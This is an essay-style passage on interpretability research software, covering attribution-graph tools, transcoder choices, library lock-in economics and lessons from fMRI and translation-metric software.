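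The default back-end inherits from HookedTransformer, which Larson plans to remove. The nnsight back-end is experimental, and Hanna and colleagues don't report whether the two produce the same graph for the same prompt. The version number can also be ambiguous. According to the Python package index, version 0.5.0 came from a fork (a separate copy of the code), not from the repository given for citation on the package's page.

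### The choice of transcoders

Tracing a model requires transcoders for it, and training them takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, for a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Most users therefore study models that already have transcoders. circuit-tracer began with two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Its list now also includes per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion, and a cross-layer set for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

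The type of transcoder can change an attribution graph considerably. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer and per-layer graphs had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph, which contained a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen.

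Shorter paths are easier to read but don't necessarily represent the model more faithfully. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features, so its graph didn't show this interaction. If the model really works that way, the simpler graph is less faithful.

### Pages, graphs and files on Neuronpedia

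Every feature in a Neuronpedia graph has a page with the texts that activate it most strongly, the tokens it promotes and a label written by a language model. The label depends on what that model is given, and an older method gave it mainly the tokens that activate the feature. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that this method labelled "citation numbers". The token after the most strongly activating one was always "8", and a new method that also supplies the following tokens produced the label "say 8". Lin made the new labels the default for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B's transcoders, but warns that they may miss patterns that extend over longer texts.

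People make such mistakes too. Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could check the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. They couldn't do the same for a feature such as "harmful request", because no complete list of inputs exists.

Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by mid-June 2025. They can also upload graphs from other software if the file follows a published schema, which Lin based on Anthropic's data format. Early examples came from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Like the names of hook points, the schema is a convention in Lewis's sense. Anyone can upload a graph, but the site's menus feature graphs from the circuit-tracer project and Anthropic's paper, and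 other authors have to ask to be included. Anthropic also released graphs that it hadn't analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them.

Since August 2025, users have been able to intervene from the graph page. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppresses the Texas features in the Dallas graph, and the model answers "Albany", the capital of New York. Suppressing the features for "capital" makes it answer "Texas". Lin calls this strong evidence for the proposed chain but not proof. Using the same model, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features to 10 times their original value, which changed the most likely answer from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%).

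### What a link lets a reader check

A link to a graph is much better evidence than a picture of one. It stores the nodes the author selected, their groups and their labels. Readers can open any feature to check whether the texts that activate it fit its label, follow edges that the author ignored, and look for paths that contradict the author's account. They can also notice unusual settings. Hanna and colleagues' links to their Dallas and Spanish-language graphs specify pruning thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, stricter than the library's default. If Neuronpedia runs the model, readers can repeat the interventions or try another prompt. They can't do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released its weights.

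Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not that the model attended to it because it had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. IOI would have the same problem. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so an attribution graph would show little more than "Mary" promoting "Mary".

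Attribution graphs include error nodes that nobody can interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues traced why Haiku had refused a malware request containing scrambled words, nearly all the nodes on those words were errors, so they couldn't find what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. Haiku has features for declining to answer that become inactive when it recognises a name, so a graph of a confident false answer wouldn't show that they had been suppressed.

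A single link also doesn't show how many prompts the author tried before choosing one. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all 12. A mechanism found on one prompt may therefore look different on another, even when the completion is the same. Authors who make a general claim should link to graphs for several wordings they chose before seeing the results.

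### The joint review of August 2025

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reviewed the method in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The review describes three implementations outside Anthropic's own system: circuit-tracer, EleutherAI's library Attribute, and Goodfire's internal code. These reproduced many of the original findings. For example, Gemma 2 2B's graph for the Dallas prompt contained the intermediate Texas step along with shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin".

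The implementations have separate code but share Anthropic's design, and Lin notes that Anthropic spent significant time helping other groups implement it. All the implementations could therefore reproduce any distortion that transcoders introduce.

The review gives two cases where this may have happened. Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found features with narrow roles. For example, one is active only for years ending close to 11, and another responds to odd numbers by promoting even ones, which doesn't help with the task. An earlier study of the task without transcoders had described the computation differently. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from training transcoders to be sparse.

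The second case is addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits. In March, Ameisen and colleagues presented the two accounts as compatible, but the August review warns that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. The later view seems better supported, since a researcher who had only the graphs would have had no reason to suspect a helix.

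Lindsey and colleagues also compared transcoder designs by replacement score, using GPT-2 and 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones of about the same total size, though not dramatically. For the clearest graphs, they recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. In another experiment, they trained the transcoders further so that replacing the model's MLPs with them would change its output less. This improved one reasonable measure of a good replacement, reducing the KL divergence from the original output from 0.33 to 0.20, but worsened another, lowering the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

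### Attention nodes and outside tools in 2026

The most important change of 2026 addresses frozen attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs based on work by the research group OpenMOSS that replaces both attention layers and MLPs with sparse features. For each attention feature, the graph page lists the features that made one position attend to another, the kind of information missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph. Neuronpedia offered these graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the announcement does not measure how well the explanations hold up under intervention.

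Other developers have begun to build on the file format. Michael Kenney's circuit-motifs loads any compatible graph and searches it for small recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology. Its results presumably depend on how heavily the graph was pruned, since the same prompt can give a graph of 27 nodes or 236 depending on the threshold. Anyone comparing patterns across uploaded graphs should first check that the graphs were pruned at the same threshold.

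Barez and colleagues include "false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding" among the risks of using interpretability for AI safety. Attribution graphs carry this risk because a clear diagram can make a partial explanation look complete, though their developers have been unusually open about the gaps. A better replacement score also may not mean a more accurate graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders had better replacement scores, but when they perturbed features, the local replacement models built from the larger transcoders showed signs of matching the original model slightly less well. Developers who compete on replacement score alone could end up with graphs that trace more of the answer back to the prompt but describe the model less accurately.

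## Why researchers adopt a library and stay with it

Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer on TransformerLens, and Kenney wrote software that searches circuit-tracer's graphs. Each addition gave newcomers another reason to learn the same tools. Economists call this a network effect, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A library can become popular this way even if few of its users have compared it with the alternatives.

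### Where network effects come from

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe three sources of network effects, and each has a counterpart in interpretability:

- Direct contact. A telephone is more useful when more people own one. Researchers whose colleagues use TransformerLens can run their colleagues' code and ask them to check their own.
- Complementary products. Buyers of a popular computer can expect more software for it. TransformerLens users can expect more tutorials, notebooks and autoencoders labelled with its hook names.
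- Service. Foreign cars at first sold slowly because buyers knew that few garages could repair them. Users of a popular library can more easily find someone to explain an error message.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a product is worth r + v(y) to a buyer, where r is the value of the product itself and v(y) is the value added by the y people who use it or a compatible product. Each new user adds less value than the one before. Buyers choose before they know y, so a product can win mainly because everyone expects it to.

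When two libraries are compatible, the users of both count towards y, the size of each library's network. Suppose that one library has 80 users, another has 20, and the value of a network to each user, v(y), is the square root of y. If the libraries are incompatible, their networks are worth 8.9 and 4.5 to each user. If they become compatible, both are worth 10, so users of the small library gain much more. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility and firms with small ones tend to want it. Developers who give their software away lose no sales by making it compatible, which may be why so many interpretability libraries work with one another.

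### How a small lead can decide the outcome

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur studied what happens when people choose, one after another, between two competing technologies. The first version of the model, in Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), has two kinds of user who arrive in random order. Suppose half of them prefer tool A by 2 points, half prefer tool B by 2 points, and each earlier adopter of a tool adds 1 point to its value for everyone.

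| User | Own preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | B | 0 |
| 5 | A | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 | A | 1 |
| 6 | A | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | A | 4 |

The eighth user prefers B but chooses A, because A's lead of 3 outweighs a preference of 2. Everyone who arrives later will also choose A, an outcome Arthur calls lock-in.

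Until one tool leads by 3, each new user is equally likely to choose either tool. (At a lead of exactly 2, some users are indifferent, and we assume they follow their own preference.) From a level start, each tool has an even chance of winning, and lock-in takes nine users on average. A head start of one user raises a tool's chance to two in three. Once A leads by 10, B would have to improve by more than 8 points to attract even the people who like it better.

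The result depends on the benefit growing without limit as more people adopt a technology. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if their benefits level off, which seems closer to the case of software libraries. The hundredth tutorial helps a newcomer much less than the first. If the benefit stops growing at 50 users, a library with 60 users offers as much as one with 500, and people can again choose by their own preference. Arthur's users also choose once and keep their choice, whereas a researcher can have two free libraries installed at the same time.

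### Typewriters and the cost of retraining

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and rival makers soon had designs that didn't need the QWERTY layout. But touch typing developed on QWERTY machines. Typists learned the layout that most employers had, which gave employers more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

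David attributes this to three conditions. The keyboard and the typist's skill had to match, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists couldn't easily unlearn their training. Manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

Researchers who have memorized a library's hook names, such as `hook_resid_pre`, are in a similar position to the typists, though learning a second library is surely easier than relearning to type.

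### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

David calls QWERTY "the wrong system" and cites US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis call the QWERTY case "highly problematic" in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. Kay (2013) argues in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* that the layout was an efficient response to the technical problems of its time.

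Liebowitz and Margolis argue that people use "lock-in" for three different situations. People may have settled on one of several equally good options, which does no harm. They may have chosen something that later proved inferior, although nobody could have known this at the time. Or they may have passed up a better option that was worth switching to and that they knew about or could have known about. Only the third is an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it can happen only under very restrictive conditions.

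Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B becomes better once enough people use it. Users who knew this and expected many others to adopt B would choose it from the start. If they didn't know, B's owner could pay early users to adopt it and recover the money later. With 100 adopters in all, they calculate that B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such payments, and A's owner up to 1,450.

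Nobody can recover money from the users of a free library in this way, so funders who subsidise a better tool have to value the research itself. Lack of information is another obstacle. Farrell and Saloner (1985) show in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that identical, fully informed firms won't stay with an inferior standard, but that firms with incomplete information can.

The evidence supports only the milder claims about interpretability libraries. Hook names are a convention in Lewis's sense, so it does little harm if they arose by historical accident. Some defaults turned out to be inconvenient for some analyses. Nobody has shown that researchers know of a library that is better overall and worth the trouble of switching to, but stay with TransformerLens because everybody else uses it.

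### How scientists say they choose software

The theory leaves open what people actually consider when they pick a tool. Joppa, McInerny and colleagues (2013), in *Troubling trends in scientific software use*, asked more than 400 scientists who model where species live why they used their software. They chose the field because its problems are scientific and not computational. Joppa later summarised the answers:

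| Reason for using the software | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Others had validated it against other methods in peer-reviewed publications | Nearly 30% |
| A close colleague recommended it | 18% |
| Personal recommendation | 9% |
| They had validated it against other methods themselves | 8% |
| The developer is well respected | 7% |

Among users of point-and-click packages, 57% gave published validation as a reason for choosing them. Joppa considers this trust misplaced because journals rarely review the code itself. That seems too harsh, since a published comparison with other methods can reveal a serious bug without anyone reading the code. It is still a concern that so few respondents had tested the software themselves, especially if their data differed from the data in the published comparisons.

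As a doctoral student, Joppa was no more careful. He ran an ecologist's program without rewriting or checking it because he knew the author, a good journal had published results from it, and many others had used it. Each of these reasons is some evidence of quality. But if most earlier users reasoned the same way, their number adds little evidence, because only the few who tested the program contributed new information.

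The survey covered one field more than a decade ago, and respondents may not have reported their reasons accurately. No comparable survey of interpretability researchers seems to exist. Ahmed (2015), a companion paper on the survey, warns that claims about a community's software habits often rest on anecdotes and personal experience, and the same caution applies to most of what people say about TransformerLens.

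### What holds researchers to a particular library

Courses probably have the largest effect, because they reach people before they form a preference. On the funding site Manifund, Callum McDougall wrote that TransformerLens had been "invaluable to the creation of" the ARENA training course. Students who finish it can patch a head in TransformerLens on the first day of a new project. To use nnsight, they would first have to learn where HuggingFace's code keeps the head's output.

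Worked notebooks also encourage researchers to adopt a library and stay with it. A student who copies the IOI notebook and changes the prompts gets the hooks, plots and metric without having to write them. Anyone who translates the notebook to another library has to check that the results still match, and journals give little credit for that work.

Released autoencoders tie researchers to a particular model and a location inside it more than to a library. Researchers prefer to use an existing autoencoder because training one takes a lot of compute. Switching libraries means translating the hook name in the autoencoder's settings, which takes minutes, and matching the other settings takes the same work in any library.

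NDIF, nnsight's remote service, draws people away from TransformerLens because it lets researchers without large GPUs experiment on models too large for any machine in their department. The cost per user can fall as more people join, but beyond some point more users presumably mean longer waits. Arthur gives hydroelectric power as an example of such diminishing returns, since it becomes more expensive once builders have used the best dam sites. Two libraries that both face diminishing returns can coexist.

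Researchers could also become dependent on NDIF. Someone who can run an experiment only on the shared service can't repeat it if the service closes or stops hosting the model. The code would still work locally, but only for people who can afford the hardware.

### What usage figures can show

A supporter of TransformerLens's funding appeal reported on Manifund that over 500 public GitHub repositories rely on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and Decode Research. According to a set of instructions for coding agents titled "TransformerLens", the project has more than 2,900 GitHub stars. These figures confirm that many people have used or noticed the library, but they are much weaker evidence of how many use it now, or why.

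The number of repositories that use a library is a poor measure of how many people use it. One repository may contain a large research project and another a student's abandoned exercises, and private code isn't counted at all. Download counts are also unreliable, because installing circuit-tracer also installs TransformerLens, which would count as a download even if the user had never heard of it. Automated tests can install a package many times a day, while a researcher may install it once and use it for a year.

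Citation counts miss researchers who use a library without citing it, and include papers that only mention it as related work. A count of published papers by library, version and settings would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one. Even that count would show only what researchers ran, so we would still have to ask them why they chose it, as Joppa's respondents were asked.

### Why so many papers study small models

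In one of the field's few systematic counts, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU. Guessing would score 25%, so many of these models did little better than chance.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest two causes for the gap. For a long time, there were few capable open models to study. But the gap persisted after better models became available, so they think engineering and infrastructure problems may also contribute. Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, and researchers then have to make their experimental code work across many machines. This explanation may be right, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues have an obvious interest in it because they develop nnsight and NDIF.

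A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes for its weights in 16-bit precision, which requires at least two high-end GPUs. A library can't remove that expense for a researcher working alone, but a shared service can spread it over many users. Much smaller models can pass the survey's 40% threshold, however. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scores about 60% on MMLU, its weights take up about 15 gigabytes, and TransformerLens supported it. For models of this size, neither missing software nor the price of a large cluster is a sufficient explanation.

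The computation needed for repeated experiments may explain more. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, about seven times as many as GPT-2 small. It also has about 65 times as many parameters, so each run takes roughly 65 times as much computation. Patching every head once therefore takes about 460 times as much. A test that takes a minute on the small model would take most of a working day on the larger one.

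Earlier results are another reason to choose a small model. Seth and colleagues could compare their circuits with 15 established IOI heads only because others had already studied GPT-2 small. This is also a network effect, but it comes from the model and the task rather than the library, so researchers would have the same reason to keep using GPT-2 small if they all switched to nnsight.

The survey can't determine how much each cause contributes. It took its papers from an existing review of interpretability research, estimated MMLU scores for models that had none, and included papers from early 2023 whose authors had probably chosen their models before better ones were available. A better test would compare the models researchers studied before and after gaining access to NDIF. If they moved to larger models, lack of access had probably kept them on smaller ones.

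### TransformerLens 3.0 as a test of switching

Developers can replace most of a library without asking users to leave it, as they did with TransformerLens 3.0 in April 2026. Meyer did much of the design work, and Larson finished the release. They kept the familiar functions for saving and changing activations but replaced the code that runs the models. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 wraps HuggingFace's code and launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

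In Katz and Shapiro's terms, TransformerLens became compatible with a much larger network. It also kept its existing network, because an alias layer translates old hook names into new ones. The makers of rival typewriters did much the same when they put the QWERTY layout on machines that no longer needed it.

This limits what we can learn about lock-in from the release. Researchers who upgrade and keep their old notebooks have hardly switched, so a smooth transition wouldn't show that switching is easy. Staying with the old HookedTransformer class wouldn't prove that researchers are stuck in their habits either, because at launch the new class lacked the old option for spreading a model over several GPUs and had different loading defaults. CircuitKIT runs on the 2.x series, and researchers can pin other projects to an old version until they need new models.

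Version 4.0 would be a better test of why users stay with TransformerLens if Larson removes both HookedTransformer and the aliases, which take work to maintain. Users would then have to rewrite old code whether they stayed or moved to nnsight, so staying would lose part of its advantage. If most of them stayed, that would be better evidence that they value the library itself. Counting how many new projects turn the old weight processing back on, and how many of those explain why, would also be informative.

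A less visible risk is that maintenance goes unfunded. In 2025, Meyer asked for donations on Manifund to build the new system, including $10,000 for two months of Meyer's own work and $3,000 for a contributor. Meyer estimated that $30,000 would be enough to manage the library for the rest of the year. That is a small sum for software that hundreds of projects depend on, but users benefit from maintenance whether or not they pay for it, so popularity doesn't guarantee funding.

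Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the first two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year. Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Larson had spent a decade developing business software and had learned about TransformerLens by working with Meyer on other projects. That background suits a library whose worst problem was engineering. The handover also shows that control of a library's defaults can pass to a new person without the researchers who use them having any say.

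### Coding assistants and the libraries they choose

Many researchers now ask an AI system to write their code, and often leave it to pick the library. In *LLMs Love Python* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), every language model tested favoured well-established libraries over high-quality alternatives. The later conference paper, Twist (2026), reports that the eight models it covers overused popular libraries such as NumPy, a package for numerical calculations. In up to 45% of cases, the task didn't require NumPy and the reference solution didn't use it.

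An unnecessary NumPy import is usually harmless, but an assistant's choice of interpretability library could affect the result because each library has its own defaults. These studies tested general programming, though, and assistants may behave differently with specialised libraries that appear less often in their training data. A direct test would be to ask several assistants to find the important heads for IOI, with no library named in the prompt, and record the library, version, patching direction and metric each one uses.

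If assistants do favour the popular library, the effect could build on itself. David compares lock-in to drawing coloured balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same colour. Suppose that 75 of 100 public projects use TransformerLens and that assistants write the next 100. Its share stays the same if they choose it for 75 of the new projects, but rises to 82.5% if they choose it for 90, and future assistants will learn from that larger share.

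People can also tell an assistant which library to use. The instruction file mentioned above, which users can install in Anthropic's Claude Code, describes TransformerLens as "the de facto standard library for mechanistic interpretability research on GPT-style language models". It also recommends nnsight for very large models and other architectures, SAELens for autoencoders and pyvene for more abstract causal interventions. But an agent that follows its examples will load GPT-2 small with HookedTransformer, patch clean activations into a corrupted run and score the result by the logit difference. If a user asked only for "activation patching", the examples would determine the library, model, patching direction and metric.

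The file is also out of date. It lists Meyer as the maintainer, describes version 3.0 as an alpha release and gives instructions for using the class that Larson plans to remove. It also incorrectly describes functions attached with `run_with_hooks` as staying active after the run, when the library removes them by default. That mistake only causes an unnecessary reset, but an error about weight processing or token positions could change a result in every project that uses the file.

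Assistants could also weaken lock-in by translating a notebook from one library to another in minutes. The researcher would still have to check the translation, preferably by confirming that both versions give the same numbers on a known example. Larson is developing a tool that uses Claude to draft the code for supporting a new model, which could make it easier for small teams to keep a library up to date. Both uses reduce the advantage of a large community. Whether they outweigh the assistants' tendency to use popular libraries probably depends on how often researchers specify what they want.

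## What shared analysis software did in brain imaging and language technology

Interpretability libraries are only a few years old, and researchers have rarely measured how shared code affects their conclusions. Brain imaging and language technology have relied on common software for longer, and researchers in both fields have measured its effects, some good and some bad.

### Three million analyses with nothing to find

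Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. Three software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, account for an estimated 80% of published fMRI results. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson measured how often these packages report brain activity that isn't there. They took resting scans of 499 healthy people and analyzed them as if the people had been doing a task. In one design, they drew two groups at random and tested for a difference between them, so any significant result was a false positive. They ran 3 million analyses with settings that should have produced false positives in 5% of them.

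When the software tested each voxel separately, the rate was 5% or lower. The errors came from cluster inference, the more popular method:

1. Keep the voxels whose p-value is below a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001.
2. Group neighbouring voxels into clusters.
3. Report the clusters that are larger than chance would normally produce.

AFNI's developers later summarised the results in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Most of the packages' standard methods had false-positive rates of 15% to 40% with a threshold of 0.01, and 5% to 15% with a threshold of 0.001.

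The third step depends on how similar the noise is in nearby voxels. All three packages assumed that the correlation between two voxels falls with their distance r as exp(−r²/2b²). In real scans it falls more slowly, and Cox and colleagues found a better fit with

h(r) = a exp(−r²/2b²) + (1 − a) exp(−r/c).

As an invented example, if b is 4 mm, the first formula gives a correlation of 0.01 between voxels 12 mm apart. If a is 0.5 and c is 10 mm, the second gives 0.16. With the higher correlation, voxels that far apart cross the threshold together more often, so noise forms larger clusters than the first formula predicts.

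By Wimsatt's standard, a researcher who found the same cluster in SPM and FSL had something much weaker than independent confirmation, because both packages relied on the same faulty assumption. The results would have seemed independent because different teams had written the three packages.

### A bug that took too much of the blame

Eklund and colleagues also discovered a 15-year-old bug in AFNI. It was in a program that smooths random noise to estimate how large clusters get by chance. The program included zeros from outside the image in the smoothing, so it set the required cluster size slightly too low. AFNI's developers corrected this in May 2015.

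Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2017), in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al*, call it unfortunate that news coverage concentrated on the bug in AFNI. In their example, fixing the bug reduced the false positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% with a threshold of 0.01, and from 11.5% to 8.6% with a threshold of 0.001. The bug explains 15% of the excess over the nominal 5% rate at the first threshold and 45% at the second. They add that they could never have identified the bug if AFNI's code had not been open.

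They also had to correct their own claims. The original paper warned of false-positive rates of up to 70%, which Cox and colleagues pointed out was the worst of more than 3,000 results. Eklund and colleagues accept that this figure gave too pessimistic a view. The paper had also questioned the validity of some 40,000 studies, roughly the entire fMRI literature. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols regrets that number and makes a rough estimate of the studies that used the worst setting:

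40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

The factors are the shares of papers that had original data, corrected for multiple tests, used clusters, and set the threshold at 0.01 or looser. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) lowers the estimate to about 2,500 of 23,000 studies. Few researchers archived the data needed to repeat the analysis, so it will mostly remain unknown which of their findings are false.

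### Default thresholds and published studies

Flandin and Friston (2017), two of SPM's developers, reply in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that cluster inference fails only with a low threshold (a p-value such as 0.01) and that this failure was already well known. Many users were either unaware of the problem or not worried about it. An early version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), gives each package's default threshold, and the NISOx blog lists the thresholds used in 480 published studies. The table combines the two for the three main packages.

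| Package | Default | Studies | Used 0.01 | Used 0.005 | Used 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 298 | 7% | 16% | 69% |
| FSL | 0.01 | 68 | 65% | 1% | 16% |
| AFNI | None | 57 | 16% | 42% | 23% |

About two-thirds of the SPM and FSL studies used their package's default threshold, which is 0.001 in SPM and 0.01 in FSL. It seems unlikely that the two groups of users had research questions that called for these different thresholds, though some may have chosen a package for its threshold or copied the threshold from an earlier paper. Most SPM users got the safer setting, 0.001, whether or not they knew it was safer.

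### Separating the package from the analyst

*Exploring the impact of analysis software on task fMRI results* (Bowring, Maumet and Nichols, 2019) reanalysed data from three published studies in AFNI, FSL and SPM, keeping the analyses as similar as possible to see how much the choice of package matters. In one of the studies, 16 adults earned money by inflating simulated balloons and lost it if the balloon burst.

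Bowring and colleagues measured the overlap between two maps of active voxels, A and B, with the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| ÷ (|A| + |B|). Two maps of 1,000 voxels each that share 400 score 0.4. In the balloon study, the average score between packages was 0.38, although all three found activity in broadly the regions the original study had reported. The packages disagreed partly because they counted different voxels as brain. FSL included 251,517 and SPM 175,269.

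A year later, Bowring, Maumet and Nichols (2020), in *Erratum*, reported that their own mistakes had affected 5 of their 14 sets of results. In a study of how people understand others' beliefs, they had set up FSL to compare participants' responses to two kinds of question instead of two kinds of story. Once they corrected this, the average overlap between packages for increases in activity rose from 0.51 to 0.71. They had also called it striking that AFNI and FSL found decreases in completely different regions, but in the corrected analysis FSL found no decreases. A good part of the apparent difference between packages in that study therefore came from an error by analysts who had every reason to be careful.

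The corrections did not all increase agreement between packages. In the third study, the correlation between AFNI's and SPM's maps fell from 0.75 to 0.65. Bowring and colleagues still conclude that weak effects found with one package may not appear with another, and the corrected results support that conclusion.

Analysts can also get different results using the same package. Bowring and colleagues describe work by Carp, who analysed one dataset in more than 6,000 ways in the same package and found that the size and location of active regions varied widely. Mahale's multiverse analysis of circuits is the equivalent in interpretability.

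The largest experiment on analysts is Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues' *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes the design. Seventy teams received scans of 108 people making risky decisions and answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and their answers varied considerably. But each team chose its software package as well as the rest of its analysis, so the disagreement between teams doesn't measure the package's effect. Assigning packages to teams at random would have separated that effect from the effects of the teams' other choices.

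The causes are still an open question, according to *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025), which provides the results of 24 typical analyses of 1,080 people so that others can investigate. Disagreement isn't inevitable, however. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* reports that the results of a study of electrical brain activity were reproduced in different packages.

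### How sacreBLEU made translation scores comparable

Researchers in machine translation usually score a system with BLEU, which measures how many of the words and short phrases in the system's output also occur in a human reference translation. The score depends on how the software splits text into tokens. Suppose the reference is "The rich-text editor crashed." and the system produces "The rich-text program crashed."

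| How the text is split | Tokens in the output | Also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At spaces | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| At spaces, with the full stop separate | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| The same, with "rich-text" as two words | 6 | 5 | 83% |

BLEU combines such shares for sequences of one to four tokens. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations in 12 language directions, changing only how the text was processed. The scores differed by about 1 point on average and by 1.8 points for German to English (31.2 to 33.0). Many papers reported improvements smaller than that. Post also checked seven well-cited papers and couldn't tell which settings four of them had used, including the paper that introduced the transformer.

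Post's remedy was a program called sacreBLEU, which downloads the reference itself, so that users can't alter it, and always splits the text in the same way. It also prints a signature to include in the paper, made up of short codes such as `tok.13a` for the tokeniser. The signature in Post's example shows that the score distinguishes capital letters and that the translation is from English to German with one reference. It also identifies the smoothing method, test set, tokeniser and software version. Post took the tokeniser from the field's annual competition so that new scores would be comparable with the competition's. Researchers who study the grammatical parsing of English already shared a program, evalb. It comes with a file that specifies details such as whether punctuation counts, and Post credits it with almost thirty years of comparable results.

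Standardizing the BLEU calculation with sacreBLEU does not make BLEU a good measure of translation quality. Post deliberately leaves aside how well BLEU matches human judgement.

### Three versions of one test

MMLU is a multiple-choice test that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used to classify models. Although every question has a correct letter, a model's ranking can depend on the software that runs the test. In 2023, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations on the same set of models, and the original code, Stanford University's HELM and EleutherAI's Harness ranked the models differently.

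The implementations differed in how they scored a model's answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM required the correct letter to be the model's most likely next token. The Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text. Suppose the correct answer is B, and a model gives B a probability of 0.25, each other letter less, and the word "The" 0.30. The original code marks the model right, but HELM marks it wrong because "The" is more likely than B. Under the Harness, the result also depends on the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer.

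A year after that comparison, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized companies for still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts. Its own results use one simple prompt format, and anyone can inspect every prompt and prediction.

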